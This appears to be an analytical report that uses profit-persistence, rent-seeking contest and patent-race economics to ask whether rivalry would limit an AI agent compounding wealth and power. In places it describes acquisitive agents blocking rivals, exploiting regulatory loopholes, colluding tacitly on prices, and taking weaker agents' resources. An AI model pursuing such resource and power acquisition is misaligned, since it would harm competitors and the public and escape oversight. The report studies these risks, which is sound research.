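# Competitive erosion of excess returns as a limit on compounding advantage

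## How rivalry could limit a compounding advantage

Competitive erosion occurs when rivals reduce an unusually high return by copying the method that produces it, undercutting the prices that support it, or bidding up the cost of its inputs. The idea is an old one in economics. Mueller (2010), in *The persistence of profits above the norm*, states the hypothesis that money and effort move toward profits and away from losses until risk-adjusted returns are equal everywhere. Under this hypothesis, any gap visible at a given moment should be a short-run deviation.

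The hypothesis bears on the worry that an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, could earn slightly more than other agents, reinvest the difference and pull further ahead. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a "capability-wealth feedback loop" in which capable agents earn money, buy computing power with it and become more capable. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a similar loop in which people and companies use their wealth to buy better agents, which they use to extract more wealth. Both works base the loop on early findings that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. Whether such a loop would go far depends on whether rivals remove the advantage before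 it matters.

This worry concerns an acquisitive agent, one that tends to gather more money, compute or influence than its task needs. Whether AI agents will be like that is disputed. The usual argument that they will is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources help with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent does not pursue something merely because it would help, just as most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that power, as that paper defines it, is not inherently rivalrous, so one agent's gain need not be another's loss. If AI agents are nonetheless acquisitive, the question is whether rivals would contain that tendency.

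### Terms

A town's bakeries are enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

- The *normal return* is the return that just keeps capital in its present use, with no reason for rivals to enter or leave. A baker who earns 6% a year, and could earn 6% elsewhere at the same risk, stays put.
- The *excess return*, written e, is the yearly return above the normal one, and e0 is its starting value. If a better oven lifts the baker's return to 16%, e0 is 10 percentage points.
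- The *erosion rate*, k, is the fraction of the temporary excess return that disappears each year. At k = 0.38, the baker's 10 points shrink to 6.2 after a year.
- The *lasting part*, f, is the excess return that remains after erosion has run its course. If the shop has the only site beside the station and still earns 2 points extra when every rival owns the same oven, f is 2 points.
- The *copying lag*, L, is the time between one agent gaining an edge and its rivals matching it. If the oven arrives in January and the shop across the road has one in July, the lag is six months.
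- *Turnover* is the rate at which the names at the top of a ranking are replaced. If three of the ten biggest bakeries are new to the top ten since 2016, turnover is 30% for the decade.
- *Concentration* is the share of a total held by those at the top, whoever they are. If the ten biggest bakeries sell 60% of the bread, concentration is 60%, even if all ten names have changed.

High turnover shows that leaders do not stay leaders, but it does not measure concentration, which is how much the leaders at any one time hold between them. AI agents' joint share therefore needs separate treatment.

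### How large the lead can get

Take two agents with equal wealth. Both earn the normal return and reinvest everything. One of them also earns an excess return on all its wealth, which starts at e0 and shrinks by the fraction k each year, with nothing lasting. In year t it is

e(t) = e0(1 − k)^t

If returns compound continuously, the natural logarithm of an agent's wealth rises each year by exactly that year's return. The normal return raises both logarithms equally and cancels out. The gap between them is therefore the sum of the yearly excess returns, a geometric series:

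e0 + e0(1 − k) + e0(1 − k)² + … = e0/k

The advantage ratio is the wealth of the agent with the edge divided by the wealth of its twin. It equals the exponential of that gap, so it never exceeds exp(e0/k). This formula, its variants and the figures calculated from them are the report's own work. Ordinary yearly compounding gives slightly lower ratios.

Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, found that company profitability returns to its mean at a yearly rate of 0.38. With k at that rate and e0 at 10 points, the gap is 0.10/0.38 = 0.26 and the ratio levels off at 1.30, so the agent ends up 30% richer than its twin, however long it runs. If rivals are slower and k is only 0.10, the ratio levels off at 2.7.

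Now let some of the edge survive. The excess return falls from e0 toward f instead of toward zero, and the log advantage after T years is about

fT + (e0 − f)/k

Only the second term has a ceiling. With e0 = 10 points, f = 2 points and k = 0.38, the log advantage after 50 years is 1.00 + 0.21, so the ratio is about 3.4 and still rising.

| Excess return | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 50 years | Ceiling |
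|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, never eroded | 2.7 | 148 | none |
| 10 points, k = 0.10, f = 0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 points, k = 0.38, f = 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 points, k = 0.38, f = 2 points | 1.5 | 3.4 | none |
| 2 points, never eroded | 1.2 | 2.7 | none |

The top row is the compounding worry with no rivals in it. Set against 148, even slow erosion is a powerful brake.

Rivals sometimes copy an edge all at once instead of eroding it gradually. If an edge of g points a year lasts for a lag L and then vanishes, the ratio is exp(gL). This is the expression for gradual erosion, exp(g/k), with L in place of 1/k. Erosion at 38% a year therefore limits the leader as much as a complete copy after 2.6 years, and erosion at 10% a year limits it as much as a complete copy after ten years.

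The ceiling applies to a multiple, so how much it matters in practice depends on the agent's starting share of wealth. An agent that starts with 0.1% of an economy's wealth and has a ratio of 1.30 ends with about 0.13%, a change hardly anyone would notice. With the same ratio, an agent that starts with 20% of the wealth in some market ends with just under 25%.

Erosion limits the gain from each edge separately. An agent that finds a new 10-point edge every ten years, each eroding at 38% a year, adds 0.26 to its log advantage each time. That averages 2.6 points a year indefinitely, and it compounds just like a permanent 2.6-point edge. Rivals who quickly copy each discovery therefore do not contain an agent that reliably makes the next one.

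### What follows from the formula

The ceiling on the advantage does not change if earning and erosion speed up equally. If an AI agent earns its excess return twelve times as fast as a human firm would, and its rivals erode it twelve times as fast, e0 and k rise by the same factor and e0/k does not change. The agent still reaches 1.30, but in months instead of years. The ceiling rises if earning speeds up more than copying. If earning is twelve times faster and copying only three times faster, the log advantage quadruples and the ceiling goes from 1.30 to 2.9.

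There is some reason to doubt that they would rise together. Winter and Nelson, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, report that industries with rapid technical change tend to grow more concentrated than slower ones, which would be surprising if imitation always kept pace with invention. Nelson and Winter (1978), in *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition*, had earlier simulated an industry in which differences in firm size come from accumulated differences in growth. Concentration there depended on how fast the available technology improved, how well firms imitated each other, and how much firms held back investment once they noticed their own market power. These three factors correspond roughly to e0, k and the share of gains that the leader reinvests.

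Erosion also doesn't shrink the lead already gained, because once the excess return has gone, both agents grow at the normal rate and the richer one stays 30% richer. The mathematics of wealth distribution also separates returns from holdings. In Frøseth's model, from *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026), each investor's ability sets the expected return and drifts back toward the average over time. Able investors still concentrate at the top, because the drift counteracts the link between ability and wealth but never eliminates it. For the wealth gap to close, the leader has to grow more slowly than everyone else for a while. *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (2016) measures this directly, using the growth rate of households at each wealth rank relative to the whole economy, which reflects taxes and diminishing returns as well as rivalry. Reid and colleagues suggest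 correcting runaway agents with taxes, ceilings and reallocation, which all act on the stock of wealth, whereas copying and undercutting do not.

Over a long enough period, a small permanent edge adds up to more than a large temporary one. A 10-point edge that erodes at 38% a year yields a total log advantage of only 0.26. A permanent 2-point edge passes that total in just over 13 years, and a permanent 1-point edge passes it in about 26.

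Persistent returns can concentrate wealth in simulated economies. In *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk* (2018), the richest tenth held about 26% of wealth in two of the four model economies and 34 to 35% in the two where either the average return or its volatility persisted from year to year. Returns drawn afresh each year had no obvious effect on inequality. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), households' returns differ by about 5 points (one standard deviation), and these differences have a yearly persistence of 0.92, so only 8% of an edge erodes each year. By the formula above, a household one standard deviation ahead would reach a ratio of about 1.9 from that edge alone. The top 1% nonetheless end up with about 24% of wealth, because luck keeps changing and some households get several good runs. Concentration goes no further partly because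 households die and poorer ones replace them. AI agents have no fixed lifespan, so this limit may not apply to them.

### What has to be true for rivals to contain the agent

The argument that rivalry would stop an acquisitive agent needs five premises, and evidence can count for or against each.

1. Rivals can copy the edge or compete against it.
2. They have the ability and the motive to do so.
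3. They act faster than the edge compounds.
4. Nothing lasting remains once they have acted.
5. The agent cannot use its gains to block them.

Whether rivals can copy an advantage depends on its source. Frøseth lists several possible sources of a persistently high return: skill at spotting undervalued assets, information from a network of contacts, access to deals that others never see, and size, which brings lower costs and better terms. A small rival can learn a skill but can't copy the benefits of size until it grows. Frøseth thinks skill earns a persistent excess return only in markets too inefficient to compete it away. He contrasts listed shares, where fund managers show little lasting outperformance, with venture capital, where managers of the best funds tend to do well again with their later funds.

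Rivals may also be able to erode an excess return but lack the motive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the success of an AI system's bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own capability. If strong agents become cheap and widely available, a possibility that *Agentic Inequality* (2025) takes seriously, most rivals will be able to compete. But the same paper warns that pricing algorithms may learn tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high by mutual restraint and without any agreement. Rivals who collude in this way share in the excess return, so they have little reason to erode it.

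*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated job market in which both tendencies appear. Language-model agents bid for work, and when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, they eroded returns by undercutting one another, and prices kept falling. But an AI agent can also do many jobs at once, and in runs with 100 agents following random policies, this let those with the best reputations take a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, was 0.70 when the market had one type of job and 0.24 when it had 64. Undercutting lowers the return on each job but does much less to limit an agent that can take all of them.

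The older evidence on the speed of copying comes from human firms. The economist Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. With a 10-point edge, the lag formula gives a ratio of 1.11 to 1.16 if rivals copy after 12 to 18 months. That is surely too low, since a rival that knows how a product works still has to bring its own version to market. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations instead, and finds that the most common delay before one firm's work shows up in another's is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A lag of 4.8 years would give a ratio of 1.6. Citations are also a loose proxy for copying, but the gap between the two measures gives a fair idea of how uncertain L is, even for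 ordinary companies.

Economists have argued most over the premise that competition leaves no lasting excess return. Wiberg contrasts the textbook prediction, that abnormal profits attract entrants who compete them away, with a substantial body of research that finds profits persisting above the norm. Gschwandtner treats the same mismatch as an empirical puzzle. Lasting returns don't always depend on secrecy, either. Bessen and Nuvolari studied inventors who shared their knowledge freely with competitors and still earned rents (income above what was needed to motivate their effort), because each new technology coexisted with an older alternative for a decade or more. For AI, Wossnig assumes that robots are reproducible and earn a competitive return, while the owner of the AI model collects a licence fee of about an eighth of output that rivals never compete away. Wossnig regards a constant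 fee as the conservative case and thinks that growing market power could push it higher.

Unlike the others, the last premise concerns what the agent does with the money. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions that superior agents could be used to exploit regulatory loopholes and monopolise digital resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that begins with no power, spends resources on acquiring it, and can then take everything held by any agent with less power. The AI does not value power for its own sake, but it acquires as much as it can, and it has to take the weaker agents' resources first so that it has enough to compete with the stronger ones.

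Blocking could matter much more when erosion is slow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that blocking lowers the erosion rate in inverse proportion to the wealth ratio, so that an agent twice as rich as its twin faces half the erosion rate. In continuous time, the ratio then levels off at 1/(1 − e0/k), where k is the initial erosion rate, provided that k is larger than e0. For a 10-point edge and k = 0.38, blocking raises the ceiling only from 1.30 to 1.36. At k = 0.10, the ceiling disappears and the ratio rises by 0.1 every year, reaching 6 after 50 years, whereas without blocking it would have levelled off at 2.7.

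## What contest theory says about how much of a prize rivals use up

Rivals who cannot copy an advantage can still spend money competing for the returns it brings. When two companies lobby for the same broadcasting licence, both pay their lobbyists, but only one gets the licence and the other cannot recover its money. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which every contestant pays but only one wins. The prize is usually a rent, and rent dissipation is the share of that rent that contestants spend trying to win it.

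Dissipation matters for compounding because contestants can reinvest only what remains of the prize after subtracting what they spent to compete for it. At 100% dissipation, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so on average they get back exactly what they put in, and nobody pulls ahead except by luck. At 50%, half of the prize's value is left to reinvest.

### Equal rivals

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of n players spends an amount x on a prize worth V, and player i wins with probability

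xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r sets how sharply the odds respond to spending. At r = 1 the contest works like a lottery, so a player who accounts for 30% of the total spending has a 30% chance of winning. When r is very high, the biggest spender almost always wins.

Take r = 1 and write X for everyone's spending together. Player i expects a payoff of Vxᵢ/X − xᵢ. One more dollar raises that player's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so it pays to go on spending until

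V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1

If all players are identical, X equals nx, and each spends (n − 1)V/n². This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own spending. Together the players spend (n − 1)V/n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so each player's expected gain after spending is V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n².

In a Tullock contest with an exponent of 1, two equal players each spend 25% of the prize and expect to keep 25%. Ten players each spend 9%, or 90% together, and expect to keep 1% each. Total spending is lower when the exponent is lower. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives it as r(n − 1)/n of the prize for exponents below 1, where r is the exponent and n is the number of players. At r = 0.5, total spending approaches only half the prize as the number of players grows.

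### Free entry

Richard Posner, a legal scholar, claimed in 1975 that competition for a monopoly uses up the whole monopoly profit. As with profits in general, others will join as long as contestants expect to gain anything. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, spell out the conditions this requires: free entry, constant returns to spending, contestants who are indifferent to risk, and no advantage for incumbents. The last condition means the claim does not cover an agent that already has an edge.

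Corcoran added free entry to Tullock's contest. According to Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, he let players join until their expected payoff equalled what they could earn elsewhere. Total spending in the long run then does not depend on the exponent r, which affects only the number of players. Higgins and colleagues add that this zero-profit result makes sense only for exponents between 1 and 2. The algebra supports this range, since the payoff reaches zero at n = r/(r − 1), which is three players at r = 1.5 and two at r = 2. At r = 1, no finite number of players brings it to zero.

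Cornes and Hartley get round this by adding an entry fee. In the lottery with r = 1, players join as long as V/n² covers the fee. A fee of 1% of the prize attracts ten players, who use up the whole prize by spending 90% of it on the contest and 10% on fees. A fee just under 25% attracts only two players, who spend half the prize on the contest and nearly all of the other half on fees. Counting only their contest spending would wrongly suggest that the winner had done well. With four entrants and r = 1, counting the fees raises dissipation from 75% to at least 91%.

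Entry doesn't always stop at the right point. Higgins and colleagues cite the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, where people invested too much because nobody could tell how many others would stake claims.

### When the highest bid always wins

In some contests the largest outlay takes the whole prize, so the odds don't shift gradually with spending. This is an all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too. Hillman and Samet analysed it for n equal players competing for a prize worth V. In equilibrium players have to randomise, because a rival could always beat a fixed bid by a dollar. Each player bids at most x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)). With two players, all amounts between zero and V are equally likely.

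Under this rule, a bid of x beats all the others with probability x/V, so it wins x on average and breaks even. The players' total expected spending equals V, whether there are two of them or two hundred. Two equal rivals are therefore enough to remove the whole expected gain, even if no one else can enter.

According to Hillman and Samet, total spending averages less than V if players dislike risk or if there is a minimum bid. With a minimum bid of 20% of the prize, total spending averages 96% of V with two players and approaches 80% as the number of players grows. The minimum bid doesn't make the players better off, because sometimes they all stay out and nobody gets the prize, so their average winnings still equal their average spending.

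In equilibrium, rivals' combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed. They also showed that two-player contests with an exponent above 2 have an equilibrium in which spending is random. Tullock had thought rivals could spend more than the prize is worth, because his formula gives totals above it when the exponent is high. With an exponent of 3, for example, two players would each spend 75% of the prize. But each would then expect to lose 25% of it and would do better by spending nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. Spending can still exceed the prize in individual contests. Their paper *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* puts the probability of this in all-pay contests at 0.50 with two players, falling to 0.44 as the number of players grows without limit. Because this overspending occurs only by chance, it doesn't give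 rivals a dependable way to wear down a leader.

### One player with an edge

Now suppose one player has cheaper lobbyists or a more efficient algorithm, so that a unit of effort costs this stronger player c₁ = 0.9 and the weaker player c₂ = 1.

In the lottery with two players, each again adds effort until the gain equals the cost. The stronger player ends up exerting more effort and wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂), or 52.6%. Both spend the same amount of money, just under 25% of the prize. The payoffs are

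- for the stronger player, V(c₂/(c₁ + c₂))² = 0.277V
- for the weaker player, V(c₁/(c₁ + c₂))² = 0.224V

Rivals use up more of the prize in an all-pay auction. The weaker player would never bid more than V, since even a certain win would then lose money. The stronger player can match that bid for 0.9V, which guarantees it 0.1V. In equilibrium it earns only that amount on average, V(1 − c₁/c₂), and the weaker player earns nothing on average. Their combined spending averages 0.9V.

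So competition uses up the gains from abilities the rivals share, but not the gain from the stronger player's advantage. The weaker player can force the stronger one to exert as much effort as the weaker one could afford, but the stronger one spends less to produce that effort and keeps the saving. How much it keeps depends on the contest's rule and the number of weaker rivals, as the following figures for its expected gain show.

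| Stronger player's unit cost (rivals' = 1) | Lottery, one rival | Lottery, very many rivals | Highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% of V | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 81% | 90% |

The third column follows from an example in Cornes and Hartley, in which one efficient player faces an unlimited number of less efficient ones. These rivals leave a player with a 10% cost advantage only 1% of the prize, but they do little to limit a player whose costs are a tenth of theirs.

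A crowd of rivals also limits how much money the stronger player can put to work at its higher return. With a 10% cost advantage, it spends 9% of the prize and keeps 1%, a return of 11% on its outlay, while its rivals just break even. If it spent more, it would earn less overall. In the compounding formula, an agent earns its excess return on all its wealth, but here an agent much richer than the prizes on offer can earn 11% on only a small part of it. To keep compounding at that rate, it has to find more contests or bigger ones.

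In the all-pay auction, one rival who matches the leader's costs is enough to reduce everybody's expected gain to zero. In the lottery with a crowd, the first few copiers don't hurt the leader, because they displace higher-cost players instead. With a 10% cost edge, up to ten equally efficient players can each keep 1% of the prize. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, show that the high-cost players drop out once there are more than ten low-cost ones. After that, each new copier cuts the others' gains, and with twenty low-cost players each keeps 0.25%. If enough efficient rivals keep arriving, competition eventually uses up the whole rent. Cornes and Hartley (2002) reach the same conclusion for many kinds of player but stress that the best kind has to be plentiful, giving as a counterexample a single player with an edge that nobody shares.

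### Moving in turn, and competing to be ahead

The results so far assume that all players choose their spending simultaneously. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, studied players who move one after another and see what earlier players have spent, with r = 1 and equal costs. With two players, the order makes no difference. With more players, sequential moves use up much more of the prize. Four players use up 90.8% and five use up 95.9%, a level that takes 24 players moving simultaneously. Fourteen players moving in sequence spend more than 16,000 moving simultaneously.

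Early players spend heavily because it discourages those who come later. The later players cut back, but by less than the early ones add, so total spending rises. By Hinnosaar's equations, the first of three players expects to keep 9.6% of the prize, the second 7.0% and the third 4.5%. If all three moved at once, each would expect to keep 11.1%. Even the first player therefore does worse when players move in turn and can see earlier spending, though it still gains more than twice as much as the last.

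In long sequences, the first player accounts for about half of all spending and therefore wins about half the time, but total spending uses up almost all of the prize. Near-complete dissipation can therefore coexist with a very uneven division of the prizes. Such a lead is worth little to an agent that wants money to reinvest, though it might satisfy one that wants whatever comes with the licence or the market position.

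A player might also try to earn more than its rivals instead of maximizing its own earnings. Evolution favors this in a small population, where a strategy spreads if it earns more than the others, even if everyone earns less than before. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that this selection raises each player's spending to n/(n − 1) times the Nash level. If everyone is certain to take part, each spends rV/n and the total is rV, so at r = 1 the players use up the entire prize however few they are. When the exponent r is above 1, average total spending exceeds the prize, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium. Players also enter at least as often as Nash players would if entry costs money. People in laboratory contests often overspend too, and one proposed explanation is that they want to do better than their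 rivals.

In a contest between two equal players, a dollar spent on tickets raises the buyer's chance of winning and lowers the rival's. Players who care about the gap between their payoffs count both effects, so each spends 50% of the prize instead of the 25% they would spend if they cared only about their own payoff. A market that keeps the most successful agents and drops the rest selects on this gap, whatever the agents themselves want.

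Competition this fierce still doesn't narrow the leader's advantage. If one of the two players again has a 10% cost advantage and both maximise the difference between their payoffs, each spends about 50% of the prize. The stronger player's gain falls from 27.7% of the prize to 2.8%, and the weaker player goes from a gain of 22.4% to a loss of 2.5%. The extra spending uses up nearly all of what the two would have gained, but the stronger player still comes out ahead by 5.3% of the prize, the same as before. In relative terms the leader may even do better, since its rival is now shrinking.

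### The Tullock paradox

Real contestants often seem to spend far less than the theory of full dissipation implies. Tullock objected that the theory explains too much, and gave examples in which total spending fell well short of the rent. This gap between low spending and large rents is known as the Tullock paradox.

Dickson lists economists' explanations for low spending within standard models. Contestants may be risk-averse or value the prize differently from one another. They may not know how many rivals they have, and so spend less in case there are none. They may also lobby as groups, whose members each leave the spending to the others. Hillman and Samet mention that connections and past relationships with officials can keep the number of contestants small, although in their own model small numbers don't reduce spending. Outside observers may also miss part of the cost, such as the entry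 fees in Cornes and Hartley's model.

The explanations have different consequences for an agent that wants to compound its gains. If the missing money went on entry, the winner has gained very little and rivalry is working as Posner said. If rivals hold back because one contestant is much stronger, low spending is a sign that rivalry has failed. In a lottery contest, two players with equal costs use up 50% of the prize. At a cost ratio of two to one they use up 44%, and at ten to one only 17%, and the stronger player keeps 83%. Observers cannot tell from the outlays alone whether some costs are hidden or a weaker rival has been discouraged from spending.

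Risk aversion is probably the least useful of these explanations here. In their paper on risk aversion, Cornes and Hartley construct a series of ever larger contests in which every player dislikes risk, yet the rent still disappears completely in the limit. An agent that enters thousands of small contests also has little reason to worry about losing any one of them, because its luck averages out.

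### When winning makes a player stronger

In a single contest, wealth does not affect the outcome. The winner ends up richer, but its chance of winning the next contest improves only if it can use the money to lower its costs. Repeated contests allow this, and some small worked examples show how the outcome changes.

Suppose two equal players meet twice in an all-pay auction, each time for a prize of V, and winning the first round lowers the winner's unit cost from 1 to 0.9 for the second. In round two, the first winner gains 0.1V on average and the loser gains nothing, so winning the first round is worth 1.1V. On average, the players together spend 1.1V on the first round and 0.9V on the second, which equals the 2V they win. Players who start equal and foresee the advantage therefore pay for it in advance, which limits compounding. An agent avoids this expense if it already has the advantage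 when the others notice it.

Being behind can also discourage a player whose costs haven't changed. Suppose the first player to win two rounds takes the whole prize, V, and each round is a lottery at r = 1. If the score reaches 1–1, each player expects to gain V/4 from the deciding round after subtracting its spending. At 1–0, the leader gets V by winning the next round and expects V/4 if it loses, so it has 0.75V at stake. The trailing player has only V/4 at stake, because winning would just take it to the deciding round. It spends 4.7% of the prize on the second round, compared with the leader's 14.1%, and wins that round one time in four. Falling behind has reduced its expected gain from 18% of the prize at the start to 1.6%.

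If the highest bid wins each round instead, the loser of the first round gives up. At 1–1, the two players' bids would use up the whole prize, so the trailing player gains nothing by drawing level, and the leader wins the second round with a bid near zero. Losers give up earliest under the rule that leaves tied players with the least, because they then gain the least from catching up.

For the lead to shrink, something outside the bidding has to help the loser. Suppose that each win lowers the winner's costs relative to the loser's by about 10%, that players treat every round of the lottery as a single contest, and that between rounds the trailing player copies back a fraction d of the gap. Let z be the natural logarithm of the cost ratio. The leader wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the average change in z from one round to the next is

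0.1(2p − 1) − dz

For small leads, 2p − 1 is about z/2, so the average change is (0.05 − d)z. The lead shrinks if rivals copy back more than 5% of it per round. If they copy less, it grows until the leader's odds can hardly improve. At d = 4%, growth and copying balance when the leader's costs are about a sixth of its rival's and it wins 86% of the rounds. At d = 2%, they balance when the rival's costs are nearly 140 times the leader's. In the all-pay auction, a small cost advantage improves the odds about twice as much, so rivals must copy back more than 10% of the lead per round to shrink it.

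The threshold applies to each round rather than each year, so the frequency of contests matters. If rivals close 38% of the cost gap each year, a rate borrowed from Fama and French's estimate of how fast company profitability fades, they easily contain the leader's advantage when contests are annual. If contests become monthly and rivals copy no faster, they close only about 3.9% of the gap per round, and the leader's advantage grows.

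## When models of industry rivalry let leaders pull away

In a contest, the rules fix the prize and each player's costs, but companies can spend money to develop a cheaper process or a better product. A leader can therefore use this year's profits to improve its position next year. Economists have modeled this kind of rivalry since the 1960s. Some of their models end with one permanent leader and others with rivals who keep catching up, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

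### Who gains more from an innovation

Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it earns with the invention and what it earns without it. A monopolist that adopts a new process gives up the profit from its old one and gains only the increase, while a newcomer has no such profit to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

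Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product for free and buy one unit less for each dollar on the price. A monopolist whose unit cost is $60 charges $80 and earns $400. If a new process cuts the cost to $10, its owner charges $55, which is below the old cost, and earns $2,025. A newcomer gains the full $2,025, but the monopolist gains only $1,625 because it was already earning $400. Arrow called an invention drastic if it leaves the old process unable to compete, as this one does. If the new process cuts the cost only to $40, a newcomer has to keep its price just under the old cost of $60 and earns $800. The monopolist's profit rises from $400 to $900, so its gain of $500 is still smaller than the newcomer's.

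The ranking can change when the invention is a new product, because a monopolist can sell both the old and new versions and charge different customers different prices. In one model in the paper *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist gains more from the new product than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller would, if and only if the new product is better than the old one.

Arrow's model also assumes that nobody else will take the monopolist's market if it doesn't invent. Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more is certain to get it. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 and two competing firms would earn 4 each. The incumbent earns 10 if it wins the patent and 4 if it loses, so it will pay up to 6. The entrant earns 4 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so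 it will pay at most 4. The incumbent therefore wins with a bid just above 4 and keeps its monopoly, a result known as pre-emption.

The incumbent outbids the entrant because a monopoly earns 10, while two competing firms earn only 8 together, 4 each. The incumbent would therefore lose more from competition than the entrant could gain. If the invention is drastic, the entrant would become the new monopolist, so it would pay as much as the incumbent.

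Pre-emption costs the incumbent 4 of its 10, and soon becomes too expensive if there are other ways into the market. Suppose two entrants each seek a different patent, and three competing firms would earn 2.5 each. To keep both out, the incumbent has to outbid an offer of 4 twice, which leaves it with 2. If it blocks only one, it pays 2.5 and is left with 1.5. It does best to let both in and earn 2.5.

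Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner keeps the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can transfer patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting disappears. The monopoly may still survive, because the entrant can sell the patent to the incumbent. With the same figures, the incumbent would pay up to 6 and the entrant would accept anything above 4. If they agree on 5, the entrant gets half of the monopoly profit, but the incumbent still has the whole market.

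### What uncertainty changes

In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) modeled research spending as raising the chance of success without guaranteeing it. She found that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time.

The replacement effect explains this reversal. While the search goes on, the incumbent earns its old profit and the challenger earns nothing. If the incumbent speeds up its research, it also ends that profit sooner. This didn't matter in the auction for the patent, because an incumbent that declined to bid was sure to lose its monopoly. Here, it may keep the monopoly for years without spending anything. Either firm would earn the same profit after making a drastic invention, so the challenger has more to gain from finding it sooner.

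Reinganum's result doesn't extend to every invention. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as the entrant, even under uncertainty. But a larger budget only protects a leader if there are few rivals. In Gilbert's example, an incumbent spends twice as much as each of its eight challengers on equally productive research. Its share of total spending, and therefore its chance of making the next discovery, is only 20%.

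Reinganum later extended the model to a sequence of drastic inventions with many challengers. The current leader always invests less than each challenger, so leaders change often, but each winner takes the whole profit until the next discovery. Erosion therefore stops each leader from compounding its advantage, even though the market is never divided among several firms.

### Races in which a small lead is enough

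In Reinganum's models, only current spending affects the chance of discovery, so no firm can get ahead before the discovery is made. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues made past research count as well. In their first model, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and the patent is valuable enough to repay the research of one firm but not both.

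The follower then gives up immediately, however short the head start. If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to reach the point where finishing the race is profitable even against a rival. It would then be certain to stay, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts. It could have won by luck, but that chance isn't enough to keep it in the race because it can never become the favorite.

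Fudenberg and colleagues then let followers overtake, or leapfrog, the leader, for example by splitting the research into two stages. A firm that is behind in the first stage may still finish it first by luck, and its chance of winning can then rise so far above its rival's that the former leader drops out. Both firms may therefore compete through the first stage, even though the whole race can support only one.

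The other way is to hide each firm's current effort from its rival. Each period, a firm can take one step toward the invention or pay more than twice as much to take two, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Suppose the patent is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If both firms have three steps left, each expects to gain 4. If the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the leader expects to gain 15.8 and the follower nothing. The follower drops out 89% of the time and otherwise takes a double step, which lets it catch up only if the leader takes a single step. The leader does so 43% of the time, so the follower has about a 5% chance of catching up in that period. A follower two steps behind always drops out.

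A larger prize makes followers persist longer, while better information about rivals discourages them. If firms learn of each other's efforts twice as quickly, the follower gives up when it is half as far behind, and as the delay shrinks to zero, any lead becomes decisive. AI agents that could monitor one another continuously would be closer to this limit than companies that learn of a rival's work months later.

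Harris and Vickers studied similar races in which luck plays no part. Gilbert reports that the unbeatable firm in such a race may have done less research so far than its rivals, if it values the prize more, is more patient or can do research more cheaply. Once the others have left, it can proceed at its own pace. Many challengers would be a serious threat if the next discovery were a lottery, but in these races extra entrants make no difference if they all start too far behind.

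Doraszelski modeled rivalry in which discovery is uncertain and firms accumulate knowledge, and found that a leader may spend less than its rival and rely on what it already knows. If experience has diminishing returns, the follower always invests more. For example, if the chance of discovery is proportional to the square root of experience, one more unit of experience helps a firm with 25 units twice as much as a firm with 100. With increasing returns, the leader has more reason to continue, but in Doraszelski's simulations a follower still tries to catch up once its own knowledge is large enough.

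### Whether the gap tends to grow

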